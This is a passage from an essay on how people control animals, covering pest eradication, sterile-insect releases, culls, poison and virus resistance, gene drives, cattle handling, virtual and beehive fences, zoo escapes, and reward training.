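Eradicating invasive vertebrates from islands has become almost routine. PestSmart's *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020) dates the first success to 1857, when Australians removed the goats from Norfolk Island. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz et al., 2022) reports that 88% of 1,550 attempts on 998 islands succeeded.

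The 88% success rate may not hold for all islands, because managers choose islands where they expect to succeed, and failures are probably less likely to be written up. Expensive attempts can also fail. In 2021, helicopters spread poison over Gough Island in the South Atlantic to kill the mice that were eating its seabird chicks alive, but a camera recorded a live mouse that December.

On Santiago Island in the Galápagos, the last goats cost far more to remove than the rest. Sailors had left goats on the island, and they were stripping its vegetation. *Bio-economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos* (Cruz et al., 2009) describes how hunters on foot, with dogs, killed most of the goats, and how other hunters shot from helicopters. The campaign removed more than 79,000 goats in under four and a half years for about $6.1 million. The last 1,000 cost $2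 million, or $2,000 each, compared with about $50 each for the others. Checking that none were left cost nearly another $500,000.

The hunters used Judas goats to find the stragglers. They fitted a goat with a radio collar and released it. Goats hate being alone, so it searched for others and joined them. The hunters followed the signal, shot its companions and left the collared goat alive to find the next group. They also created what they called Mata Hari goats, sterilised females given hormones that kept them in heat for months, which attracted males hiding elsewhere.

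A Judas goat makes the search more efficient because it finds other goats much better than a person can. It does not know that it is helping the hunters. The method depends on how social the target species is, and Bomford and O'Brien note that it fails with feral pigs, which are less sociable.

### Sterile insects

Nobody can hunt down flies one by one. In the late 1930s Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, began to consider using the flies' mating to control them instead. If a female mates with a sterile male, her eggs don't hatch, and if she mates only once in her life, she never produces young.

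Suppose an area has 1,000,000 wild females and as many wild males, and that the population would normally stay the same size. A factory releases 2,000,000 sterile males in each generation, which compete for mates as well as the wild males do. A third of the males are fertile, so a third of the females have young, and the next generation has 333,333 females. The sterile males now outnumber the fertile ones by six to one, so only one female in seven has young, and the next generation has 47,619 females. The generation after that has 1,107, and the following one has fewer than one.

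In general, if N is the number of wild females, S is the number of sterile males, and R is the factor by which the wild population would otherwise grow in a generation, the next generation has

R × N × N / (N + S)

females. The population shrinks only if S is greater than (R − 1) × N. A population that would grow fivefold therefore needs more than four sterile males for every wild one. With R at 5, the 2,000,000 sterile males in the example would be too few, and the flies would increase to about 1,670,000 females in the first generation.

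For a fly population that would otherwise grow fivefold, the table compares releasing 9,000,000 sterile males per generation with applying an insecticide that kills 90% of the flies.

| Generation | Females, with sterile males | Females, with insecticide |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 131,579 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 9,480 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 62,500 |
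| 5 | fewer than one | 31,250 |

The two methods are equally effective at first. The insecticide then halves the population each time, while the sterile males become more effective as the wild flies become rarer. A goat hunter becomes less effective as goats become rarer, but a sterile male searches as hard for the last female as for the first, and he can recognise her.

The calculation is less exact in practice, because factory flies usually compete poorly with wild ones and new flies can arrive from outside. But the method worked very well against the New World screwworm, a fly whose females usually mate only once and whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and sometimes people. Knipling's colleagues sterilised flies with radiation and in 1954 wiped out the species on the Caribbean island of Curaçao within months. They cleared the south-eastern United States by the end of the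 decade. Flies from Mexico kept reinfesting the south-west, where there were more than 90,000 cases in 1972, so the programme moved south. The United States had its last case of that era in 1982, Mexico declared itself free in 1991, and by 2006 the programme had pushed the fly back to the eastern end of Panama.

South America was still full of screwworms, so the programme had to keep dropping sterile flies over eastern Panama every week to stop the wild flies from moving north. This kept cases in Panama to about 25 a year until 2023, when there were more than 6,500. The fly spread through Central America, helped by people who moved infested cattle, and reached southern Mexico in November 2024. In August 2025, US health officials confirmed a case in a person who had returned to Maryland from El Salvador. By September, Mexico had found a case less than 70 miles from Texas.

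Knipling's condition explains why the programme couldn't just use its existing supply of flies against the outbreak. The plant in Panama could produce about 100 million a week, enough for a narrow strip of land but not for most of Central America and southern Mexico. The method still worked, but people had needed so few flies for decades that they had given up much of the capacity to produce them. A plant in Mexico that had once made about 500 million a week had closed years earlier. The US government stopped importing Mexican cattle and announced a new plant in Texas designed to produce 300 million flies a week.

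### Culls that missed their aim

People often kill animals to reduce a harm the animals cause, such as disease or the loss of sheep. Even when they succeed in killing the animals, the harm may not decrease.

British badgers carry bovine tuberculosis and can pass it to cattle. Between 1998 and 2005 the government ran an experiment to test whether culling badgers would reduce the disease in cattle. Researchers chose 30 areas of about 100 square kilometres each and put them in groups of three. In each group, one had repeated culls across the whole area, one had culls only around farms with infected cattle, and one had none.

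The culls around infected farms seemed to increase tuberculosis in cattle. In 2003 the researchers found 27% more outbreaks there than in the areas without culling, and the government stopped that part of the experiment. For the widespread culls, *Positive and negative effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle* (Donnelly and colleagues, 2006) reported 19% fewer outbreaks inside the culled areas but 29% more on land up to two kilometres outside.

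The likely reason is that badgers live in groups with stable territories, which limits how many others they meet. When a cull removes some of a group, the survivors wander further and mix with their neighbours, and infected badgers carry the disease to new places.

Whether a cull reduces disease overall depends heavily on the size of the culled area. A circle of 100 square kilometres has a two-kilometre ring around it that covers about 84 square kilometres. If cattle herds are spread evenly, the extra outbreaks in the ring outnumber those prevented inside the circle. Around a circle of 1,000 square kilometres, the ring covers only about 237, and the cull prevents more outbreaks than it causes. The trial areas weren't perfect circles, and the harm outside them faded after the culling ended while the benefit inside lasted longer. Even so, a farmer who carries out a small cull could easily increase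 the disease he is trying to stop.

England began culling over larger areas in 2013 and has since killed more than 200,000 badgers. Birch and colleagues reported in 2024 that outbreaks in the culled areas had fallen by 56% by the fourth year, but they could not separate the effect of culling from that of other measures, such as stricter cattle testing. Torgerson and colleagues reanalysed the original randomised trial the same year and argued that it showed no effect of culling in either direction. Members of the original team replied with analyses that supported their first conclusions, and researchers still disagree about the effect of culling after nearly three decades.

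Wielgus and Peebles (2014) studied 25 years of records from Idaho, Montana and Wyoming and found that more livestock died in the year after people had killed more wolves. They suggested that killing breeding wolves breaks up packs and leads to more breeding pairs. Other researchers reanalysed the same records and found that fewer livestock died after more wolves were killed. Wolf numbers, livestock losses and wolf killings all rose together for much of the period, so the result is sensitive to the statistical method.

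In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Leandra Merz and colleagues found that public wolf hunting in the north-western United States reduced livestock losses only slightly. Each wolf that hunters killed saved about 0.07 farm animals, or about one cow or sheep for every 14 wolves. The hunting did not reduce the number of wolves that government agents killed for attacking livestock.

Most wolves never touch livestock, and a hunter in the forest can't tell which ones do. Killing the wolves responsible works better than indiscriminate hunting. Bradley and colleagues (2015) found that after a pack in the same region attacked livestock, it typically attacked again after 19 days if nobody removed any wolves. Removing part of the pack extended this to 64 days, and after removal of the whole pack it was about two years before the next attack in the area. The cull that protects livestock longest therefore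 requires the most knowledge of which wolves are responsible.

### Learning and resistance

Rats have made people change their poisons several times. A wild rat typically eats only a little of a food it hasn't met before. If it feels sick afterwards, even hours later, it avoids that food in future. Traditional poisons act quickly, so a rat that has eaten too little to die learns to leave the bait alone, which is called bait shyness.

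In the early 1950s, pest controllers began using warfarin, a poison designed to get around this defence by acting too slowly for a rat to connect the illness with the food. Warfarin blocks an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which the body needs to make blood clot. The rat feels well for days while its clotting fails, so it keeps eating the bait and eventually bleeds to death.

By 1958, some rats on Scottish farms were surviving warfarin. In 2004, geneticists traced the resistance to changes in the gene for the enzyme that warfarin blocks. The resistance spread without any rat learning anything, because a few happened to carry a protective version of the gene and the poison killed their competitors.

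Resistance can spread quickly, and it spreads faster the more ordinary rats a poison kills without eradicating the population. Suppose one rat in 10,000 is resistant, each round of poisoning kills 95% of the others, and the survivors breed back to the original number, with offspring taking after their parents. After three rounds, 44% of the rats are resistant, and after four rounds, 94% are. If the poison killed only half of the ordinary rats each round, the resistant ones would take about 14 rounds to become a majority.

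Chemists then developed stronger poisons of the same type, including the brodifacoum that cleared Hawea Island. Some rats and mice now resist several of these too. Song and colleagues reported in 2011 that house mice in parts of Europe got one resistance gene by interbreeding with another species, the Algerian mouse.

Australia's rabbits went through the same process with a virus. In 1950 scientists released myxoma, which killed more than 99% of the rabbits that caught it. Milder strains soon became common, because a rabbit that lives longer has more time to infect others. The rabbits also became more resistant. Fenner and his colleagues tested young rabbits from one district against a standard strain that killed 90% of rabbits with no history of the disease. After the district had been through seven epidemics, the strain killed only about a quarter of its young rabbits.

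Wild insects can evolve resistance even to the release of sterile males. During a campaign against the melon fly on Okinawa, Hibino and Iwahashi (1991) found that wild females in one area had become unwilling to mate with factory-bred males. The campaign still succeeded, partly because workers released enormous numbers of flies. Eradication ends this evolution only if it finishes before resistance spreads, which is another reason not to attempt it unless it can be done quickly.

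### Gene drives

A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that gets into more than half of an animal's offspring. Normally, each of a parent's two copies of a gene reaches about half its offspring, so a gene that harms its carriers tends to die out. In the most common design, the drive makes an enzyme that cuts the matching place on the other chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so the animal then has two copies and passes one to nearly all its offspring.

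Suppose 1% of the gene copies in a population carry a gene drive, carriers with one copy pass it to 95% of their offspring, and it does them no harm. After seven generations the drive makes up 58% of the copies, while an ordinary gene would still be at about 1%. If the drive also makes females with two copies infertile, the population can collapse as the drive spreads. People would need to release relatively few animals, whereas a sterile-insect campaign has to keep producing insects in a factory until the campaign ends.

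Kyrou and colleagues (2018) built such a drive in *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that spreads malaria. It disrupts a gene that females need to develop normally. They released it into two caged populations, and both died out within 11 generations. Mice have proved harder, but Gierus and colleagues (2022) developed a drive that males pass to most of their offspring and that can make females infertile. In their computer model, about 250 modified mice eradicated an island population of 200,000 in around 20 years.

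Gene drives would make it much cheaper to reach the last animals, because the animals would pass the drive to one another by mating. Resistance would still be a problem. The drive's enzyme cuts the target gene, and if a cell repairs the cut without copying the drive, it can leave a gene that still works but that the enzyme no longer recognises. Animals with that gene have a huge advantage in a collapsing population. Earlier mosquito drives failed in cages for this reason. Kyrou and colleagues avoided the problem by targeting a stretch of DNA that varies very little between mosquitoes, presumably because most changes to it are harmful. But they tested the drive in only two cages, and a rare harmless change might still turn up among billions of wild mosquitoes.

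A gene drive is also hard to confine. Mice reach islands as stowaways on ships, and they could leave the same way, carrying the drive to places where nobody wants to eradicate them. Researchers have therefore proposed drives that cut only a gene variant that every mouse on the target island has but many mice elsewhere lack. Such a drive would spread poorly on the mainland, but its designers would first have to find an island whose mice are genetically different enough.

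## Designing the surroundings: fences, chutes, traps and locks

The builders of Western Australia's emu fences needed to know which way the birds walked and what kind of fence would stop them.

A fence only blocks an animal, but more elaborate designs use what the animal notices, fears and seeks. The animal doesn't have to understand the design or agree to it. A mouse goes after the peanut butter in a trap as it would anywhere else, and the trap works because a person foresaw what the spring would do and the mouse did not. Environment design relies on foresight and needs no shared language, so it should suit a controller whose main advantage is intelligence.

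### Moving cattle

A grown cow can weigh 600 kilograms, so nobody can push one onto a truck. Shouting at cattle, hitting them or shocking them with an electric prod can excite them, which makes them harder to move, and they then take 20 to 30 minutes to calm down. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist at Colorado State University, describes a gentler method in *Understanding Flight Zone and Point of Balance for Low Stress Handling*.

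An animal's flight zone is the area around it where a person's presence makes it move away. Cattle turn to look at a handler who stands just outside the zone, and turn and walk away when he steps inside. The zone can extend up to 50 metres around range cows, compared with 2 to 8 metres for feedlot cattle, according to *New economical race and crowd pen designs*. Completely tame cattle have no flight zone, so a handler has to lead them instead of driving them.

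An animal walks forward if the handler is behind its point of balance, which is usually at the shoulder, and backs up if he is in front of it. Many handlers make the mistake of standing near the animal's head while trying to make it go forward. To move a line of cattle along a chute, a passage one animal wide, the handler walks past them from the front of the line to the back, and each animal steps forward as he passes its shoulder. He then returns to the front, keeping outside the flight zone.

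The handler should step back as soon as the cattle are going the right way, because his retreat rewards them for moving. If he stays too close, they may run, turn back past him or rear up in the chute. Grandin describes how Chris Schachtschneider of Oregon State University loaded bulls into trailers where there was no handling equipment. He backed off every time a bull looked at the trailer or stepped towards it.

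Grandin also recommends curved chutes. In *Serpentine cattle chute gives handling advantages*, she argues that a curve hides the pen at the far end until the cattle are part of the way along. If the handler works from the inside of the bend, the curve also uses the cattle's tendency to circle around a person. She writes that a curved chute usually needs one fewer worker than a straight one.

A rancher writing for On Pasture (2014) had the opposite experience. Cattle kept refusing to enter the ranch's curved chute, which had solid wooden sides and looked like a dead end from a cow's position. They readily entered the straight, open-sided chute that replaced it. The rancher had also taken a course in handling cattle before rebuilding, so the new chute may not fully explain the improvement.

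Research on solid sides is mixed too. Grandin's *The Visual, Auditory, and Physical Environment of Livestock Handling Facilities* (2021) cites an experiment in which cattle preferred a chute with light showing through its side, and a slaughter plant where adding a solid side improved movement. A solid side probably helps when it blocks the view of something alarming outside and hinders movement when it hides the way out.

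### What the designer overlooks

Cattle sometimes refuse to enter a chute they walked through easily the week before. At Colorado State's research station, the cause was a new fuel tank that reflected the sun. In an experiment Grandin describes, researchers led young horses past a plastic playset 15 times, until the horses ignored it. When the researchers then turned it 90 degrees, the horses reacted as if they had never seen it.

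People miss such things because they know that something like a fuel tank is harmless. *Low stress handling of cattle will be easier*, a checklist on Grandin's website, lists 18 common distractions, including a coffee cup on the floor, a jiggling chain and the moving blades of a fan that is switched off. It advises handlers to get into the chute and look for them. *Factors that impede animal movement at slaughter plants* (1996) surveyed 29 Canadian plants and found that eight had motor noise or hissing air that made animals stop, and three had draughts blowing down the chutes.

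The repairs are often cheap. Grandin reports that workers at one plant used electric prods on 38% of pigs before they put a lamp at a dark chute entrance, and on 4% afterwards. At another entrance, redirecting a draught reduced the share of cattle that bellowed because of a prod from 4.5% to zero. The drop for pigs is large, but these are before-and-after figures from single sites, mostly Grandin's own, and the workers may have become gentler for other reasons.

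How workers handle the animals matters as well as the equipment. Grandin's *Livestock-handling assessments to improve the welfare of cattle, pigs and sheep* (2017) compares surveys of how often workers used prods on cattle. Large American feedlots used them on 4% of cattle or fewer, while 30 Californian ranches averaged 23% and ranged from 0 to 73%. Grandin suggests the feedlots did better because they trained their staff more.

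Even specialists can guess wrong about what cattle like. In *Effects of LED Lighting Characteristics on Cattle Movement and Chute Choice Behavior*, a thesis that Grandin supervised, Havard (2026) let 200 cattle choose one at a time between two chutes with different lamps. In 60% of trials, they chose the lamp that flickered more, was dimmer and showed colours less accurately, although earlier work suggested that flicker would put them off. The side that lamp hung on also affected the choice, and the lamps differed in too many ways to show what the cattle were responding to.

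### Virtual fences

A virtual fence is a boundary on a map, enforced by a collar. The collar tracks the animal's position by satellite and plays a rising tone as the animal approaches the boundary. According to *Behavioral Adaptations of Nursing Brangus Cows to Virtual Fencing*, the tone stops if the animal stops or turns, but if the animal keeps going, the collar gives it a mild electric pulse. A farmer can move the boundary without moving any posts.

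Virtual fencing combines environment design with coercion, and it avoids the main problem with dog shock collars, which is that a trainer has to notice the offence and press a button at the right moment. The cattle collar reacts to nearly every approach to the boundary, and its warning tone lets the cow avoid the pulse by turning back. In the deterrence condition, p is close to 1 for a cow that keeps walking and q is close to 0 for one that turns back.

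*Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake, and milk* reports how 32 dairy cows learned the virtual fencing system. Some moved to a new plot every week and the others every day. The figures are averages per cow per day.

| Period | Tones, weekly move | Tones, daily move | Pulses, weekly move | Pulses, daily move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8.2 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
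| Week 1 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Week 2 | 9.8 | 16.3 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Week 3 | 9.4 | 16.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Week 4 | 6.4 | 14.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

During training, the cows turned back at the tone about two times in three. By the fourth week they did so at least 93% of the time, and each cow got a pulse about once every five or six days. The cows that moved daily heard more than twice as many tones by then but got no more pulses. They had apparently learned what the tone meant, rather than where one boundary lay, and used it to find each new boundary.

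Younger animals learn in a similar way. In *Welfare indicators for young dairy heifers managed with virtual fencing*, a Swedish trial, the average number of tones per heifer rose from about 6 in the first period to 32 in the last, while pulses fell overall. In *The Effectiveness of Virtual Fencing of Bull Calves*, the number of pulses differed clearly among 17 Angus calves, but there was no clear pattern that would predict which calves would get the most.

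Virtual fences keep most cattle in most of the time. *Training Rarámuri Criollo Cattle to Virtual Fencing in a Chaparral Rangeland* reports a containment rate of over 99%. An animal that spends 99% of its time inside a boundary is still outside for about 14 minutes a day. That matters little on open rangeland but is dangerous beside a motorway. The pulse is mild, so a cow with a strong enough reason to cross, such as a calf on the other side, can walk through it. A wire fence is therefore safer where an escape would cause serious problems, such as between a bull and a neighbour's cows.

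### Beehives against elephants

Elephants are strong enough to walk through most fences a small farmer can afford, but they run from the sound of disturbed bees. Lucy King and her colleagues at the charity Save the Elephants designed a fence that uses this fear to protect farms beside Tsavo East National Park in Kenya. They hang a beehive or a dummy hive every ten metres and join the hives with wire. An elephant that pushes against the wire shakes the hives, and the bees come out.

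*Impact of drought and development on the effectiveness of beehive fences* (King, Tiller and colleagues, 2024) followed up to 26 farms for nine years and recorded 3,999 approaches by elephants, counting the same animal again at each farm and on each visit. In 1,007 cases (25%) the elephant broke through the beehive fence. In another 343 it walked in through a gap that the builders had left near the house to keep the bees away from the family. In the remaining 2,649 it stayed outside the farm or ate from an unfenced plot next to the fenced one.

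According to the paper's abstract, the fences reduced crop raids by up to 86.3% in peak crop seasons. This is the average of six seasonal rates, so a season with no breaches counts as much as one with 1,833 approaches. If we pool the elephants from all six seasons, the share that did not break through falls to 79%. In both figures, an elephant that went through a gap does not count as a failure. Over the whole nine years, about a third of approaches ended with an elephant inside the fenced plot.

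It is also unclear how many elephants the bees deterred, because some would have walked past anyway and others may only have moved to the unfenced plot. But the team put the fences where elephants most often came in, which biases the comparison against the fences. The elephants showed no sign of getting used to the fences.

The fences failed most often after a drought. Only 288 mm of rain fell in 2017, less than half the usual amount, and the share of hives with bees dropped from over 60% to 7.7%. Few elephants broke through that year, probably because there was little worth eating. After good rains in late 2018, the crops recovered faster than the bees. Between November and January, only 28% of the hives had bees, and 28% of the elephants that approached broke in. One farmer reported 100 elephants inside his fence on a single night, but rain washed away the footprints before anyone could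 check.

Farmers also have to want to maintain the fence. The charity paid between $550 and $850 for each farm's hives. The honey brought in about $2,250 over nine years, or less than $90 per farm. That would not repay the cost of the hives, so whether they are worth the money depends on the crops they save, which the researchers did not measure.

### A trap for one dachshund

In November 2023, a miniature dachshund called Valerie got out of her pen while her owners were on holiday on Kangaroo Island, off South Australia. Strangers tried to catch her and she ran into the bush. Her owners searched for days and then had to go home. About a year later, according to Smithsonian magazine, people around nine miles away began to see a small dog with a pink collar.

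Lisa and Jared Karran, who run Kangala Wildlife Rescue, thought it would take a few days to catch Valerie. MPR News (2025) reports that they first put out about a dozen cage traps, each with a plate of food inside. Valerie weighed four kilograms and had spent most of her life as a pet, but she ran from people and cars and stayed out of the cages.

So the rescuers studied her habits instead of chasing her. They put up cameras to learn where she went, and left chicken and tuna for her. They then built a larger pen with a door they could close from a distance, and lured her in with the scent of a shirt her owner had worn, as Kinship's *Runaway Dachshund Missing for 529 Days on a Remote Island* describes. They caught her in April 2025, after 529 days. CBS News reports that the effort took more than 1,000 volunteer hours and 3,100 miles of driving.

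The remote-controlled door let the rescuers wait until the dog had gone far enough into the pen before they closed it. An ordinary cage trap closes when the animal touches something inside, and if it closes too early, the animal learns to avoid cages. A dog can come and go through an open door for days and get used to the pen, and this dog had no earlier failed attempt to learn from.

They clearly planned better than she did, since she had no idea that anyone was studying her. But catching this one small dog took over 1,000 hours, even though she had lived with people and liked her owner's smell, advantages that trappers rarely have with wild animals.

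### Cockatoos and bins

Sulphur-crested cockatoos, large white parrots common in Sydney, have learned to open household rubbish bins. A bird grips the edge of the lid with its beak, lifts it, and walks along the rim towards the hinge until the lid falls back. *Innovation and geographic spread of a complex foraging culture in an urban parrot* (Barbara Klump and colleagues, 2021) reports that surveyed residents had seen this in three suburbs before 2018 and in 44 by the end of 2019. The behaviour tended to spread to neighbouring suburbs first, which suggests the birds were copying one another.

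Residents responded by putting bricks on the lids, tying the lids down or wedging objects into the hinges (Klump and colleagues, 2022, *Is bin-opening in cockatoos leading to an innovation arms race with humans?*). Some cockatoos learned to push the bricks off, and some residents moved on to stronger measures. Neighbours tended to use similar methods, so people were probably copying one another too.

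It is easy to make a box that a cockatoo can't open, but a bin's lid must also fall open when the lorry tips it upside down to empty it. A resident can strap the lid shut, but somebody must then remove the strap shortly before the lorry arrives each week. A brick on the lid is less trouble because it falls off when the bin is tipped, but a cockatoo can also push it off.

The birds also get a lot of practice. Cockatoos in western Sydney have learned to drink from public fountains by turning a twist handle. *Emergence of a novel drinking innovation in an urban population* reports 525 attempts at a single fountain in 44 days, or about 12 a day. Only 41% of the observed attempts succeeded, but a bird loses very little when it fails. Nobody designed the fountains to keep birds out, so this is not a contest like the one over bins.

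### Orangutans that got out

Zoo enclosures are a harder test, because professionals design them to hold the animal. In the late 1960s, keepers at the Omaha zoo in Nebraska found five orangutans in the trees near the elephant building. The orangutans had climbed down into the dry moat around their enclosure, gone through a furnace room and up a ladder, and pushed open the building's glass doors. Jerry Stones, the head keeper, told the story on Radiolab's *Fu Manchu* (2010).

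Stones assumed that one of his staff had left the furnace room unlocked. When it happened again, he threatened to fire whoever was responsible. Some days later, keepers watching from behind a hill saw a male orangutan called Fu Manchu fiddling with the door until it opened. They found sticks in the yard and guessed that he used them as tools, so they searched the yard every day before letting the orangutans out. The orangutans escaped again. Stones then noticed a wire shining in Fu Manchu's mouth. It was about four inches long and bent to fit between his lower lip and his gum, and he had been using it to pull back the latch.

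The story rests mainly on what Stones remembered more than 40 years later. He dated it to 1966 or 1967, but Neme's *Orangutan Houdini Author's Note* gives October 1968. It adds that Fu Manchu had earlier twisted off padlocks, and that staff had replaced them with stronger ones under steel plates. The primatologist Rob Shumaker told Radiolab that he could not prove Fu Manchu had meant to deceive the keepers, though he had no doubt of it. The searches would have failed either way, because the keepers were looking for the wrong tool in the wrong place.

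San Diego Zoo had a similar problem in 1985 with an orangutan called Ken Allen, who had escaped twice from a new enclosure with a seven-foot-wide moat. The Los Angeles Times' *Keeper Uses Gorilla Tactics to Nab an Ape Escape Artist* describes how a keeper dressed as a visitor and hid behind rocks. He saw Ken brace his hands against one wall of the moat and his feet against the other, and inch his way up. At the top, Ken brushed against an electric wire that the zoo had added after his last escape, but it seemed to have little effect on him.

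Animals less intelligent than apes can also escape. DW's *Uncaged! When animals escape their zoos* describes a raccoon in south-west England that dug her way out after unusually wet weather softened the ground. Searchers failed to find her, but she later returned to her mate on her own.

### Who spends more time on the barrier

Fu Manchu could work on the furnace room door whenever he was in the yard and nobody was looking, while Stones had a whole zoo to run and thought about the door only after an escape. A captive animal may have little else to do, and its keepers spend only a few minutes a day on each enclosure. The animal can therefore spend far more time on the problem than the designer, although the designer may think much better per minute.

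Many attempts can make up for a low chance of success. If each attempt has a probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A barrier that stops 99.9% of escape attempts can still be a poor one if the animal keeps trying. Suppose an orangutan tries something new ten times a day and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it out. The chance that it has escaped is 26% after a month and 97% after a year. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a real animal may improve with practice or give up.

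Adding more locks helps less than we might expect if the animal can learn to open them one at a time. Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013), in *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem*, gave ten Goffin's cockatoos a box of food held shut by five interlocking devices. One bird opened it without help within five sessions of up to 20 minutes each. Five others opened it after watching another bird or learning the locks in stages. Once a bird had solved a lock, it rarely failed on that lock again.

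If a bird has a one in ten chance of opening each lock on a given try, its chance of opening five in a row by luck is one in 100,000. But if it keeps what it has learned, it needs an average of only ten tries per lock, or 50 in all. The designer would do better with locks that give no sign of progress until the last one opens.

Animals usually have more time to test a barrier than people have to watch it, but many stop testing it once it has hurt them. People can also watch closely for a short period. After two escapes that Stones had blamed on his staff, the Omaha keepers watched the door from behind a hill and learned that an orangutan was opening it.

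A design can also respond to each test without a person there, as a virtual-fence collar does. In the dairy trial, the cows that moved daily each tested the collar about 14 times a day. If a collar's battery died, its cow could find out within hours, probably before the farmer unless the system alerted him. Beehive fences have the same weakness when the bees leave.

Around the end of 2018, the Kenyan farmers and the researchers closed the gaps in the beehive fences with a cheaper barrier, a wire hung with tin cans containing stones. An elephant that pushes the wire rattles the cans, which may scare it off or wake the farmer in time to chase it away. King and colleagues recorded only 16 elephants entering through the gaps in the next two years, compared with hundreds before. Part of the drop came from fewer elephants visiting the farms in those years.

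## Reward and training

A chute works on cattle because they walk away from people anyway. Often, though, a controller wants an animal to do something it has no reason of its own to do, such as sit on command or stop at a kerb. The controller can then create a reason by rewarding the act.

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of an act, such as reward or punishment, make it more or less frequent. Training with rewards usually involves a signal, an act and a consequence. The trainer says "sit", the dog sits, and the dog gets a biscuit. Over many repetitions, the dog sits more often when it hears the word. If sitting at other times earns nothing, it also learns to wait for the word.

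A reward has to come quickly, because an animal tends to repeat whatever it was doing just before the food arrived. If a trainer takes five seconds to find a biscuit after a dog sits, he may reward the dog for standing up again. Many trainers therefore use a clicker or a whistle. They give food after each sound until the animal expects it, and can then use the sound to mark the moment the animal does what they want, even from a distance.

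A reward can't strengthen an act that never happens. In 1943 the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues wanted a pigeon to knock a wooden ball down a toy bowling alley. They waited to reward its first swipe at the ball, but the bird didn't swipe. So they rewarded it for looking at the ball, and then for movements more and more like a swipe. Within minutes it was knocking the ball all over the box. Skinner called this method shaping.

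### A cat and its carrier

Many cats see their carrier only when they are about to go to the vet, so they learn to avoid it. In 2018 Pratsch and colleagues tested whether shaping could change this in 22 healthy adult cats that lived at a veterinary university in Vienna. According to dvm360's *Carrier Training Cats for Veterinary Visits*, each cat first rode in a carrier for ten minutes to a mock clinic, waited for five minutes and had a physical examination. The researchers then trained half the cats over six weeks and took all 22 on the same trip again.

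Lombardi's *Study Shows Cat Carrier Training Reduces Stress* describes seven training steps. The trainers began with only the bottom half of the carrier. They gave a cat food for approaching it, then for putting its front feet in, then for getting all the way in and staying there. They repeated this with the top on. Next they moved the door slightly, and later closed it for longer and longer while they tossed treats through it. Then they lifted the carrier and walked a few steps with it. The last three steps took place in a car, first with the engine off, then with it running, and finally on short drives. A cat moved to the next step when it reached the goal of the current one, or after at least six attempts.

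Each trained cat had 28 sessions of about eight minutes, less than four hours in total. Three of the 11 finished the whole course. On the second trip, all 11 accepted treats, compared with four of the untrained cats, and the trained cats' examinations were shorter. They no longer hid or panted, and the number that resisted a rectal thermometer fell from six to two. They mewed in the car as plaintively as before. The untrained cats were also calmer on the second trip, though less so than the trained cats, so familiarity explains some of the improvement.

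The genius in Cegłowski's example could probably use treats to train his cat to enter its carrier if he had six weeks, but he could not do it if he started on the morning of the appointment.

### How much behaviour a reward buys

A trainer's rewards compete with everything else the animal could be doing. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein studied pigeons that could peck either of two keys, each of which delivered grain at unpredictable intervals. The share of pecks a key received was roughly the share of the grain it provided. This became known as the matching law:

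B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how often the animal does each of two things, and R₁ and R₂ are how many rewards it gets from each. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* lists experiments in which pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans roughly followed the law. An option that provides 75% of the rewards typically gets 70 to 75% of the responses, according to *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*.

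Herrnstein later extended the law to a single act by treating everything else the animal might do as the alternative. *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* gives his formula, in which the rate of the act is

B = k × R / (R + Rₑ)

k is the most the animal could do of the act if it did nothing else, R is the rate of reward for the act, and Rₑ is the rate of reward from everything else. Suppose a dog in a garden gets 16 rewards an hour. Four are treats from a trainer for walking beside him, and the other 12 come from sniffing, digging and chasing squirrels. Walking beside the trainer should then make up about a quarter (4/16) of the dog's behaviour. The table shows how the trainer could increase that share.

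| Trainer's rewards per hour | Other rewards per hour | Trainer's share of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 25% |
| 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 16 | 12 | 57% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% |

If a trainer raises his treats from four an hour to 16, a little over half of the dog's behaviour goes to what he rewards. If he keeps to four an hour but moves the dog to a bare room where it finds only one other reward an hour, the share is 80%.

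Animals usually divide their time a little more evenly than this. A common correction raises the ratio of the rewards to a power, about 0.8 in animal experiments according to *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*. A trainer who supplies 4 of 16 rewards would then get about 29% of the behaviour, and a trainer who supplies 4 of 5 would get about 75%.

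A trainer's leverage therefore depends heavily on the animal's alternatives. Captivity removes many of them, and hunger makes food worth more relative to the rest. If a hungry dog values a treat three times as much as before, and its other rewards aren't food, the trainer's four treats count as 12 and his share in the garden rises from a quarter to a half. The food training in the Florida collar trial may have failed because the dogs valued chasing the lure more than a treat.

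The matching law describes averages, mostly from experiments in which rewards come at unpredictable times and behaviour has had time to settle. It doesn't predict what an animal will do at a particular moment. An owner whose dog does what they want 80% of the time has impressive control in a garden, but not enough to keep the dog safe beside a busy road.

### Pigeons in the nose of a missile

During the Second World War, Skinner's Project Pigeon tried to use pigeons to steer a gliding bomb. *Pigeons in a Pelican* describes how his team put each bird in a jacket and harness that left only its head and neck free. A lens in the bomb's nose would project the view ahead onto a screen in front of the bird, which had learned to peck at the target for grain. Pecks at the centre of the screen would keep the bomb on course. If the target drifted to one side, pecks there would open air valves that steered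 the bomb back.

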